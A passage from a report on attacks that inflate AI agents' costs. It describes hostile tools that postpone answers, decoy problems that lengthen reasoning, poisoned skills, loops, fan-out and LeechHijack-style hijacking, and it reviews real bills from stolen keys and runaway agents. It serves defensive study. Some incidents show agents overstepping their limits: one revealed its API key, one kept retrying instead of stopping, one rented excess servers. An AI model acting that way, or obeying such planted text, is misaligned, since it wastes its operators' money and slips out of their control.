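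The difference between the last two columns is also the extra cost if caching fails. With Claude Fable 5.2, the session costs 23 times as much without caching. A company that sets its budget from ordinary bills assumes that caching will keep working, even when an outside tool behaves badly.

Storage surcharges add little by comparison. A 25% surcharge on the 202,000 new tokens adds about $0.40 with Claude Fable 5.2. Google will start charging for cache storage on some Gemini 4 models, including Neon, in January 2027.

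The cost of output can reasonably be ignored only when the session doesn't use caching. If the model writes 500 tokens per call, the hundred calls produce 50,000 tokens, which cost $2.00 with Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 2% of the session's cost without caching and about 35% with it. Output also becomes input on later calls if the program keeps it in the history. Providers bill reasoning as output even when the customer receives only a short answer. OpenAI notes that a higher reasoning setting can raise the total cost without changing the price per token.

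A single call can be expensive too. The largest input GPT-6 Astra accepts costs $9.22, and its longest answer, 128,000 tokens, costs another $6.40. Gemini 4 models can write up to a million tokens in one answer, which would cost $15 with Gemini 4 Neon.

Some models cost more per token once a prompt passes a certain length. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones, and the higher price applies to the whole prompt. One extra token can therefore raise the input cost of a call from $0.40 to $0.80. Claude Opus 5.5 costs the same per token for a prompt of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

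### From cloud bills to agent bills

Attacks on metered spending are older than AI agents. Christofer Hoff, then chief security architect at Unisys, named the problem "economic denial of sustainability" in a blog post that *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) dates to November 2008. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it stops working. If the site's owner rents cloud computers automatically as demand rises, the site may stay up while the bill grows. Hoff pointed out that an attacker could disguise such traffic as legitimate use.

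Cohen (2009), in *Cloud Attack*, brought the idea to an online forum on cloud computing, where several participants objected that it was old. One recalled that hackers used to take revenge on companies with bad customer support by advertising their toll-free sales numbers as free sex lines. Another compared it to click fraud, in which someone generates false clicks on a competitor's paid advertisements. He saw a difference in who bears the loss, since Google and Yahoo took responsibility for dealing with click fraud, while Amazon left its cloud customers to protect themselves.

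Hoff agreed that the idea was "not particularly new". He worried that most businesses lacked the resources of Amazon or eBay to detect such traffic and simply expected their provider to handle it. In *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the cloud version in Kubernetes, widely used software for running cloud applications.

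The term "denial of wallet" came into use in serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs a small program, called a function, whenever an event such as an upload occurs and bills for the time it runs. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined the attack as deliberately triggering functions on a large scale until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. They found no publicly recorded attack, so they estimated the damage with a cost calculator.

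One example is a function that shrinks a phone photo in about three seconds. If an attacker controlled 1,000 machines and each sent 2,000 requests an hour, the bill would be roughly $40,000 after a month. Programs called "leeches" send requests slowly enough to stay under rate limits and look like real users.

Costs in that model rise linearly with the number of requests. The $40,000 covers about 1.4 billion requests, or roughly three thousandths of a cent each. A single agent session of 100 calls, at $3.64, costs as much as about 130,000 of these requests. An attacker who targets agents may therefore need only a few emails, whereas Kelly and colleagues assumed a network of hijacked machines.

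The content of a request already affected its cost in serverless computing. Kelly and colleagues measured a function that took 0.24 seconds to shrink an image 540 pixels wide and 9.9 seconds to shrink one 8,640 pixels wide. They also discussed the "billion laughs" attack on programs that read XML, a format for structured data. A short XML file defines ten items, each made of ten copies of the one before. When a program reads the file, the copies multiply at each step, as in fan-out, until there are a billion.

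Programmers can limit the size of an image or the number of expansions in a file before the work starts, because they can check both by inspecting the input. An agent's workload depends on what the text means and on the choices the model makes along the way, so even a two-line email can lead to a hundred calls. A time limit on a serverless function caps the cost of each request, but the context limit caps only one call in an agent's session.

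Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can make in a given period, are also a weaker defence for agents. OWASP notes that each request in a long session stays within its own budget and so doesn't trigger them, while the total across many sessions can reach hundreds of dollars. Blocking outside addresses would not stop the requests either, because they come from the company's own agents with valid credentials.

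A high bill can have causes other than an attack. One participant in the 2009 discussion cited a speech that attributed most launches of large numbers of Amazon's cloud machines to software errors. An agent can likewise make a hundred calls because of a bug, a broken tool or a difficult invoice. An investigator cannot distinguish these cases from an attack using cost records alone, and also needs the text that the agent read before its calls increased.

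## How attackers make an agent's work more expensive

An ordinary injection has to make an agent do something it shouldn't, such as leak data or redirect a payment, and a defender can watch for that action. An attacker who only wants to raise the bill can let the agent finish its task correctly. The agent uses tools it has permission to use, and each request to the model provider looks normal, so only the total spending is unusual.

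Security filters tend to miss these attacks. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, tried three detectors on documents containing their attack, and none flagged it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, gave the complete records of attacked runs to two safety models, which flagged fewer than 3% of them. Both models screen for unsafe content, and the attacked runs contained none.

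The staff who might notice the cost often work outside the security team. SC Media quotes Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, as saying that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work.

### Attacks by part of the bill

An attacker can raise a session's input tokens, output tokens or tool fees, or make the system carry out more calls and more runs.

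| Part of the bill | How an outsider raises it | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Retained input | Supplies long text that later calls include again | A document or tool result that the agent reads |
| Number of calls | Postpones the real answer or leads the agent in a circle | Usually a tool or skill that the agent uses |
| Output and reasoning | Adds a problem for the model to work on | Any text or image that the agent reads |
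| Tool fees and computing time | Prompts extra paid queries, or keeps processors busy | Text the agent reads for queries; the tool's own code for computing time |
| Number of runs | Supplies ever more topics to investigate | A source that the agent researches |
| Any of these, to do the attacker's own work | Gives the agent an unrelated task | Usually a tool that the agent calls |

An outsider can also raise the price of the same tokens by disrupting caching, for example with a tool that responds slowly.

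The access an attack requires, shown in the last column, matters as much as the size of its effect. In the accounts-payable system, anyone who sends an invoice can add text for a model to read, so every supplier can attempt the attacks on reasoning. Most attacks on the number of calls need a hostile tool, which in this system only the operator of the company-information service, or someone who has broken into it, can provide. In other systems, attackers can publish a useful-looking tool and wait for companies to install it.

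### Long results that stay in the context

The formula for growing input costs comes from Zhang and colleagues' *Persistent Billable State*, which also measured how far a hostile tool can exploit that growth. The paper assumed that the victim's agent already had permission to call the tool. The attacker controlled only the text that the tool returned, and had no stolen credentials or access to the victim's computers. Each result was a plausible, correctly formatted answer with extra text and a reason to call the tool again.

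The study covers 243 runs on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The researchers tried six strategies, which differ in how the tool's results change over the session. They could calculate a dollar cost for 69 attacked sessions and nine ordinary ones.

| Strategy | What the hostile tool does | Sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Returns a long result each time and asks for another call | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
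| Changing form | Varies the format and length of its results | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Several tools | Spreads the repeated calls over more than one tool | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
| Delayed growth | Starts with short results and lengthens them later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Long answers | Prompts the model to write at length | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Adaptive | Adjusts the length to stay below an apparent limit | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
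| Ordinary sessions | No attack | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

*Session costs at list prices, calculated by Zhang and colleagues.*

Of the 69 attacked sessions, 51 cost more than 10 cents, while no ordinary session cost more than 2.5 cents. Two of the strategies have only three priced sessions each, so their figures are rough.

In the study, a direct attack on Mistral Large reached an amplification factor of 14,293, which is the input processed over the whole session divided by the input of the first call. The baseline was very small because each session began with a trigger of 2 to 10 tokens.

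The factor by which an attack multiplies input tokens depends on the size of the first call. If a hostile tool returns 800 tokens after each of a session's 30 calls, the retained results add 348,000 input tokens, which cost $1.04 at $3 per million. If the first call contained 100 tokens, the session's total input would be 3,510 times that of the first call. If it contained 10,000 tokens, which is more typical of an agent with long instructions and many tools, the factor would be 65, although the attack would add the same $1.04.

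Ordinary sessions also have factors above 1, because every agent resends its earlier text. The median factor for these sessions in the study ranged from 1 to 55, depending on the model. A company comparing attacks should therefore look at the extra dollars per session and the cost of a normal session of the same kind.

How expensive an attack becomes depends mostly on how many turns the model takes. When attacked directly, Llama 3.3 70B ended all nine sessions within two turns, and the average factor was 22.6. When the tool began with short results, the model's average factor was 385.7. Across the combinations of model and strategy, the average factor and the average number of turns had a correlation of 0.79.

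Zhang and colleagues also compared attacked and ordinary sessions that all made exactly four tool calls, and the attacked ones cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much. A long tool result adds little to the cost if the session ends soon afterwards, so attackers have a strong reason to prolong the session.

### Tools that postpone the answer

A tool can prolong a session by withholding its answer. Zhou and colleagues made ordinary MCP servers hostile by changing only the text the model receives. An ordinary server answers the first call, but the hostile version reported that the request was still in progress and required further calls, each containing long filler text. It rejected any call in which the agent had shortened the filler. After a set number of rounds, it returned the same answer the ordinary server would have given.

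Most of the extra tokens are therefore output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. They appear in the tool calls rather than the final answer, so a user who reads only the answer sees nothing wrong.

The researchers tested six open models on 464 questions, each of which needed one tool. Output increased most for Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per question under attack and 87 without it, a factor of 658. It gave the right answer after a prolonged session 78.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% with the ordinary server. On the other set of questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell less, from 98.1% to 96.2% under attack, while its output rose by a factor of 315, from 260 tokens to 81,830.

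These factors also depend on small baselines. Seed-32B has the smallest factor, 65.5, but it wrote 85,037 tokens per question, more than Mistral Large wrote at 658 times its baseline. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, the 57,255 tokens would cost $1.15, compared with about three cents with Claude Haiku 5.5.

The attack doesn't require much sophistication. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the hostile text, but a version they wrote by hand still resulted in about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per question. It was less reliable, with success rates from 50.2% to 88.5%.

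When a company runs models on its own hardware, these attacks use up its computing capacity instead of raising its token bill. Under attack, the energy Llama 3.3 70B used on one set of questions rose from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. Other work on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed.

All of these results come from a simulator. The researchers replaced live tool outputs with fixed ones, gave the agent a single tool for each question, and ran the models themselves. An agent in a company usually has other tools, including some that let it avoid writing the filler.

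### A hostile skill in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack in a complete installation of OpenClaw, the assistant that LivePI also used. The attack was in a skill that presented the extra rounds as a verification procedure required by the data provider. Many real services require several steps before they release data, so the agent had no obvious reason to refuse.

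| Model | Ordinary request | Attacked request | Cost factor | Correct result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 | No |

*Median costs at July 2026 list prices, with the strongest version of the attack.*

Input rose by a factor of 2.74 to 16.40 across the three versions of the attack, far less than in the simulator. Much of the difference comes from the agents' other tools. OpenClaw can run commands, so the models often wrote a short script to produce the filler instead of writing it out, and no model's median output exceeded 5,333 tokens. The baselines were also much larger, since an ordinary request to OpenClaw used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The models differed as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulator.

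Scripts reduced the output but not the cost of the extra rounds, because each round sent the long context again. DeepSeek V4 Flash used scripts early on, and its input stayed at about 2.8 times the baseline no matter how much filler the skill required.

Dong and colleagues priced all input at the uncached rate, so their dollar figures are upper bounds. About 95% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's input under attack came from the cache. If cached input cost a tenth of the uncached rate, the attacked request would cost about 21 cents and the ordinary one about 5 cents, so the attack would still multiply the cost by about 4.5.

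The attacked request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the only one that failed. The session outgrew the model's context, OpenClaw shortened the history, and the user paid for a run that never returned the expected result. A company that measures cost only for successful tasks would overlook such a run.

Whether a user notices the extra work depends on how they use the agent. In one typical attacked run, Gemini 2.5 Pro made nine more model calls and six more tool calls than usual and took 56 seconds longer. A chat window may show all these calls, while a terminal may show only short progress messages. In a scheduled run, the user may see nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill.

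The attacker must get the skill installed. Dong and colleagues list a public skill registry, a compromised software component and access to the victim's computer as possible routes. They add that an injection could lead an agent to write and install such a skill itself, which would make the attack possible for someone who can only send text. They installed the skill themselves for their tests, so the results do not show how often any of these routes works.

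### Loops made of reasonable steps

A hostile tool can also send an agent into a loop. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) placed a malicious MCP server alongside ordinary tools. Each call it prompted was trivial or plausible, but together the calls formed a cycle. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting token use reached 142 times the normal level.

A check on individual calls is unlikely to detect this, because no single call is wrong. The monitor has to examine the sequence of calls. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* also reports that the loops made agents worse at their tasks, so users may notice a loop more easily than a postponed answer.

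Agents can fall into loops without any attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied deployed agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord. The agents got into long conversations that used up resources, and they readily started background processes with no stopping condition, even when the request was harmless. The paper also cites earlier work in which prompt injection caused endless loops of actions more than 80% of the time. An outsider may therefore only need to trigger a weakness the agent already has.

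The checking agent and the research agent in accounts payable could form such a loop if the first kept rejecting a supplier's name as incomplete and the second kept returning the same name. The orchestrator could then start each of them again and again, even though neither had made an unreasonable request.

### Longer reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. Kumar and colleagues increased this reasoning by planting an unrelated problem, which they call a decoy, in a document the model would read. The model worked on the decoy before answering the user's question.

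The attacker only needs to change something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code project. Kumar and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could test the altered text on the target model or a similar one. In their tests, a decoy tuned on OpenAI's o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than one tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. So an attacker may not need to know exactly which model a company uses.

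Attacks raised o1's reasoning from 570 tokens to 7,150 on one set of factual questions, a factor of 13, and from 160 to 7,440 on another, a factor of 46. The attacked totals are nearly the same, and the factors differ mainly because the second set's questions were easier. Accuracy did not fall on either set.

At $20 per million output tokens, 7,440 tokens cost about 15 cents. One extra company query in accounts payable would cost the manufacturer $1, so a supplier could do more damage by planting text that prompts an unnecessary query than by planting a decoy. But the decoy is harder to block with a limit on tool use, because the agent makes no additional tool call.

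A decoy does more damage when the attacker also writes the surrounding document. When the researchers fitted the decoy to its document, GPT-5's reasoning rose from 560 tokens to about 15,500, while accuracy stayed at 86%. A fraudulent supplier can do this because it writes the whole invoice.

Within one call, a decoy cannot make the model write more than its maximum answer length. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of the decoy attack and measured at most about 13,000 output tokens per question, while their own hostile server drew at least 57,000. They put the decoy in the user's question because their tests did not involve retrieved documents, so the comparison is only approximate.

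Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in files that coding agents use. The largest increases in reasoning came from poisoned skills.

| Agent and model | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, poisoned skill | Output, ordinary | Output, poisoned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

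*Average tokens per task, as reported by Kumar and colleagues.*

Reasoning rose by 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode. The paper's abstract reports a maximum of 17 times for coding agents, but the highest figure in its detailed results is 12.7. The generated code passed all its tests in every condition, so a developer who checked only the code would have found no sign of the attack.

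For Codex and Claude Code, the increase in output matters more than the increase in reasoning. Codex wrote about 7,300 more output tokens per task but only about 600 more reasoning tokens, because the coding agents created extra files to solve the decoy. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude Code as more robust than the others because decoys in ordinary project files barely raised its reasoning token count, but its output still more than doubled in those cases. A monitor that counted only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the extra cost.

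Newer models were no better at resisting these attacks. In the same kind of attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 1,700 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5 about 3,900. GPT-5 wrote about two thirds more than o3-mini, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. Attackers can make a model generate more unnecessary tokens if it is able to reason for longer.

Images can have a milder effect. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant details to images, which raised reasoning by 1.5 times in Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times in GPT-5 and 2.7 times in Kimi K2.6. The increases were small in absolute terms, between 600 and 2,400 tokens, but a scanned invoice could still carry this kind of attack.

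### Computing time and flaws in agent software

Some tools run on the company's own machines or in containers it rents by the minute. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that occupy processors or graphics chips with heavy computation, or delay the agent with endless loops, repeated retries or long pauses. Such a tool may still return a valid result.

To make a tool pause, the attacker must control its code, not just its text. A pause costs the company twice if it rents the container by time and the delay outlasts the provider's cache.

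Other attacks exploit ordinary programming errors in the software around the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes AgentDoS, an automated testing tool that Luo and colleagues built to find places where an outsider could exhaust an agent's resources. The survey reports that the tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, with no false alarms. Fifteen of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

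Errors in how an agent manages its resources, however long it holds them, are easier to deal with than a misleading document because developers can repair them. If an agent starts a process for each request and never closes it, for example, a programmer can fix that once for every user. No comparable repair prevents a model from working on a decoy.

The 20 agents were popular open-source programs, so the count doesn't show how common such flaws are in commercial products. But a company using one of these programs should apply security updates even if it trusts the documents its agents read.

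### Fan-out

Forcepoint simulated an attack on an agent that researches a topic by looking up related ones. According to SC Media, a poisoned source returned an inflated list of related topics each time the agent consulted it. Singh explained that the agent was following its instructions to investigate related items. She described a blog post with a long list of fake related articles, which a research agent might keep following for an hour.

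Without limits, the simulated agent made 500 tool calls, which cost $10. A second agent had a call budget and a limit on how many levels of further research it could start. It also had a circuit breaker, a control outside the model that halts a run when it passes a limit. This agent made one call, which cost $0.02.

The $10 figure depends on the 500-call maximum and the price of two cents per call that Forcepoint chose for the demonstration. The simulation used a made-up lookup instead of a live website, and Forcepoint said it had not seen this attack in practice. An agent that stops after one call may leave its research unfinished, so a company has to weigh the saving against the lost work.

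Singh expects the cost to be much higher without the maximum, because each result can contain several new topics. The flat price also does not include the cost of the growing context. If a single agent made 400 calls in one session, with the token counts and prices from the earlier example, the input alone would cost about $484 without caching or $51 with it. Separate agents with short histories would spend less on tokens but could start many more calls.

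Tool fees can matter more than token costs. The manufacturer in the accounts-payable example pays $1 per company query, so 500 queries would cost $500. A firm that can edit its own profile in the company-information service could list hundreds of supposed subsidiaries. The research agent would have good reason to look them up, since checking a supplier's owners is a normal part of the job.

### Work done for the attacker

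The attacks described so far waste the victim's money but give the attacker nothing beyond that loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, studied attackers who want the victim's agent to do work for them. They built a tool that performs its advertised function correctly but can also add an unrelated task to its results. The agent treats the task as part of the user's job and completes it with tokens the victim pays for, and the answer goes to the attacker.

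The attacker must publish a tool that a company installs and that its agent calls, and the tool must be able to contact the attacker's server. The tool doesn't need to violate any permissions. The attack differs from LLMjacking, in which attackers use stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense, because the victim's own agent makes the calls with valid credentials.

The researchers tested models from DeepSeek, Qwen, OpenAI and Google in agents that ran in the cloud, on the user's own computer or partly on each. The attack succeeded 77.25% of the time on average and raised resource use by 18.62%. The small increase helps the attacker, who benefits for as long as the victim keeps using the tool.

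A spending alarm that goes off when a task costs twice the usual amount would miss an increase of 18.62%. For an ordinary invoice, which uses $0.42 in tokens, that increase is about eight cents. Over 10,000 invoices it comes to about $780, and the same tool could be running in many companies at once. Normal variation between invoices could easily hide the increase, so finding it would require a record of which text prompted each piece of work.

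An attacker may not need to install a tool. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes agent resource hijacking, in which a request, outside content or a lasting setting leads an agent to use a valuable resource for someone else. These resources include computing power, credentials and access to company workflows. An agent may refuse to reveal a secret key but still use it to complete a stranger's request. A test that only checks whether the key appears in the agent's answer would miss this misuse.

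The definition depends on who asked for the work, who owns the resource and what the work is for. An access log usually doesn't fully record any of these. For example, a manufacturer's supplier might use the remarks on an invoice to ask for a report on a competitor's finances. The manufacturer's research agent has permission to buy that information, so the log would show an ordinary query made with a valid login. The manufacturer would pay for the report, and the supplier would receive it if any of the agents could send a reply.

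## What real bills show

The most expensive session in Zhang and colleagues' tests of hostile tools cost $3.40. Companies and individuals have reported bills in 2026 ranging from a few thousand dollars to $1 million. Most of these began with a stolen key, and a few with a software fault.

### Stolen access

The security company Sysdig dates LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models at a victim's expense, to May 2024. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated several cases at financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

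Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings in November in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about $2 per call and at least 17 calls per second.

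An attacker with a stolen key chooses the model, the length of each request and the number of requests, so stolen access can cost much more than the laboratory attacks, which had to work through one agent's session.

A large number of requests does not always mean a large bill. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, but gives no cost. Attackers also send very cheap requests. According to Help Net Security, one group that collected keys from public code tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

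Intruders usually got in with a stolen cloud credential and then expanded their access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an intruder who signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and selected expensive models. The intruder kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits, and checked the victims' billing pages to track the charges.

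A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had AI services switched off and the attackers turned them on. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a relative of the owners of a Brazilian tyre shop described a $14,000 bill. The shop's API key was for Google Maps, but it also gave access to Gemini.

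InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports another $14,000 loss, at a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Attackers stole the agency's AWS keys from a rented server and ran up the charges in one day. The agency had experimented with a chatbot on a cheap model, which should have cost less than $100, but the keys gave access to every model on the service.

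A small software company in Mexico lost more. It normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, but in February 2026 a thief with its API key ran up $82,314 in about two days. The figure comes from the victim's Reddit post, as recounted in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) calls this a 455-fold increase, but that compares two days of spending with a month's. The hourly rate rose almost 7,000-fold. By early March, the company had asked Google for relief but received no adjustment.

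### The resale market

Attackers can sell model access almost as soon as they steal it. Google's researchers found that some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run services that pool and resell stolen access. The attacker who made 500,000 calls was supplying one of these services, Jet Night, which offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, so the researchers believe Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

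Another reseller, silver.inc, charges 40% to 60% below list price, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. At that discount, the reseller would take in $400,000 to $600,000 by selling all of the access that costs a victim $1 million.

Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar grey market in "transfer stations", which pass customers' requests to official providers through a changing set of accounts. Many are advertised on Chinese-language shopping sites. In cases that Unit 42 handled, attackers connected stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes after the credentials were exposed, and charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered the theft. Victims are unlikely to recover the money.

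Many customers are developers who want cheap access, but the operator may send their prompts to a weaker model than the one they paid for or search their sessions for sensitive data.

Most of these figures come from companies, including Google, that sell security services and so have an interest in large numbers. Victims' own accounts are fewer, but they also describe large charges within days.

### A key that an agent gave away

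The most detailed account by a victim comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server through a web page that should have required a Google login. AI had written most of the page's code, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off, leaving the page open to the internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker looked through lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent on the page for the key it used to call its model, and the agent revealed it. The attacker used direct prompting rather than indirect injection. Access controls had failed before the model received the request, but the agent could reveal the key only because it could read it.

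The attacker used the key for about three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000 at commercial prices, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. Its evaluations use large numbers of tokens and often produce spurious errors, so heavy use and error messages seemed normal. Its internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to every user. METR also received no bill that would have drawn attention to the usage, and it could not set a spending limit on that type of key.

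Two months later, attackers probed METR's public systems, apparently seeking money and possibly access to advanced models. They used agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. METR believes they obtained no private data.

### Faults without an attacker

Agents have also run up large bills by themselves. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a Mandiant case in which an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. The charges were about $50,000, and the agent disrupted ongoing business transactions.

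*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent's job was to resolve discrepancies in a financial company's ledger. It came to a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person.

The calls cost about $3.30 each. That would pay for more than 400,000 tokens of fresh input with Claude Fable 5.2, so the calls probably carried a very long history or used other expensive services. The agent made more than four calls per second, which suggests it was running many at once.

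The second case began in May 2026, when an agent asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Its operator had told it to index the network and had given it full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent rented five powerful servers and other services, then repeatedly reapplied its setup instructions, which created duplicates. The operator learned of the cost a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

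Some members of the network appear to have tried to waste the agent's resources, so the incident was not purely an accident. Lan Tian's first-hand account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), has sections titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent". Egress traffic is data leaving a cloud service, which AWS charges for, and a tarpit is a trap that keeps an automated visitor busy. InfoQ attributes the bill to the servers the agent chose and duplicated, and does not mention these efforts.

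| Victim | Cause | Cost | Duration | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of access to Jet Night, against its will | Stolen keys | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 |
| Financial company | Loop after a corrupted value | About $50,000 | Under 1 hour | At least $50,000 |
| Mexican software company | Stolen key | $82,314 | About 2 days | $1,700 |
| METR | Key revealed by an exposed agent | About $600,000 in free credits | About 3 weeks | $1,200 |
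| Three-person agency | Stolen keys | $14,000 | 1 day | $580 |
| Operator of the DN42 agent | Oversized and duplicated servers | $6,531, later $1,894 | About 1 day | $270 |

*Hourly averages are calculated from the reported costs and durations.*

The accounting agent spent money faster than the thieves did in three of the four theft cases. A company that watches only for unfamiliar logins would miss a loss like this, because the agent used its own valid credentials.

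Victims often learn of the spending late. InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and that AWS's budget alerts rely on the same data. In the tyre shop's case, an automated warning arrived two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.

It is hard to say how common such accidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, reviewed more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, no outside attacker was involved. Its text counts 19 cases of financial harm, but its chart shows 10. Both counts include trading agents that lost money, so the number of runaway bills is even smaller. Companies have little reason to publicise a bill they could pay, so public reports probably miss many of them.

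### Planted content and large bills

None of these losses is a confirmed case of planted content causing a large bill, and SC Media reports no such case for the fan-out attack that Forcepoint simulated.

Some real incidents come close to a large bill caused by prompt injection. Google's researchers mention people who manipulated customer-support chatbots into doing unrelated work, such as writing code, which is a small-scale theft of model use. Mandiant investigated a criminal group, TeamPCP, that compromised software components and stole credentials for AI services. Help Net Security reports that the group also used prompt injection against AI coding assistants. Planted text could therefore lead to a large bill indirectly, by helping an attacker steal a key, but the report doesn't link any particular bill to an injection.

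The accidents show that an agent with valid access can spend tens of thousands of dollars before anyone stops it, even without a malicious instruction. The trigger can be as small as the null value in the accounting agent's input, which a detector that looks for planted commands would not have flagged.

These bills don't prove that an attacker could cause the same failure on purpose. An outsider would need to know which value makes the tool fail and have a way to put it in the ledger. A supplier can put odd values on an invoice, but usually can't see how the agent responds. The manufacturer's most expensive invoice in the earlier example cost about $130 to process, so an attacker would also need about 385 invoices like it to cause a $50,000 loss.

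The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that large attacks of this kind are rare, since someone would investigate a $50,000 charge. It is much weaker evidence that small attacks like LeechHijack's are rare, since few companies would investigate them. Even a large loss could be misclassified, since the accounting agent's logs might look the same as if a supplier had deliberately sent the corrupted value.

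### Who would gain

Resellers have the clearest motive to attack metered spending, but they have little use for planted documents. Their customers want prompt answers to their own questions, which a stolen key provides directly. An agent hijacked through an invoice would have to fit the extra work into its normal tasks and send the answers out. Resellers may turn to hijacked agents if keys become harder to steal, but keys remain easy to find. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Demand also seems strong, since Techzine reports that the average price of a stolen AI account doubled in 2026.

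Some groups want the computing power for themselves. Techzine describes a group linked to China that runs openly available models on victims' computers, where commercial providers cannot monitor what it does. Unit 42 adds that states could use transfer stations to collect the output of better models and train their own on it.

None of the documented bills involves a competitor, although one could try to raise a rival's costs, much as click fraud uses up a rival's advertising budget. The motive is weak in accounts payable, where a few hundred dollars would not affect a manufacturer. It would be stronger against a small company that sells an AI service at a fixed price, because that company would pay for every extra token itself.

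Extortionists would have to show that they could keep running up charges and would stop if paid. A planted document is poorly suited to this because the victim can delete it or switch off the agent. Stolen data gives them more leverage because the victim cannot get it back. Both extortion cases that SecurityBrief reports from Google's research involved stolen data, including drug research, source code and an AI model.

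Saboteurs do not need to profit from an attack. A former employee or an angry customer might be satisfied with the bill or the disruption that comes with it, as when the accounting agent interrupted live transactions. The members of DN42 who tried to waste an agent's resources were annoyed by its unwanted presence and had no money to gain. An agent that deals with the public will be exposed to many more people with such motives than one that reads only invoices from registered suppliers.

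## Limiting what a misled agent can do

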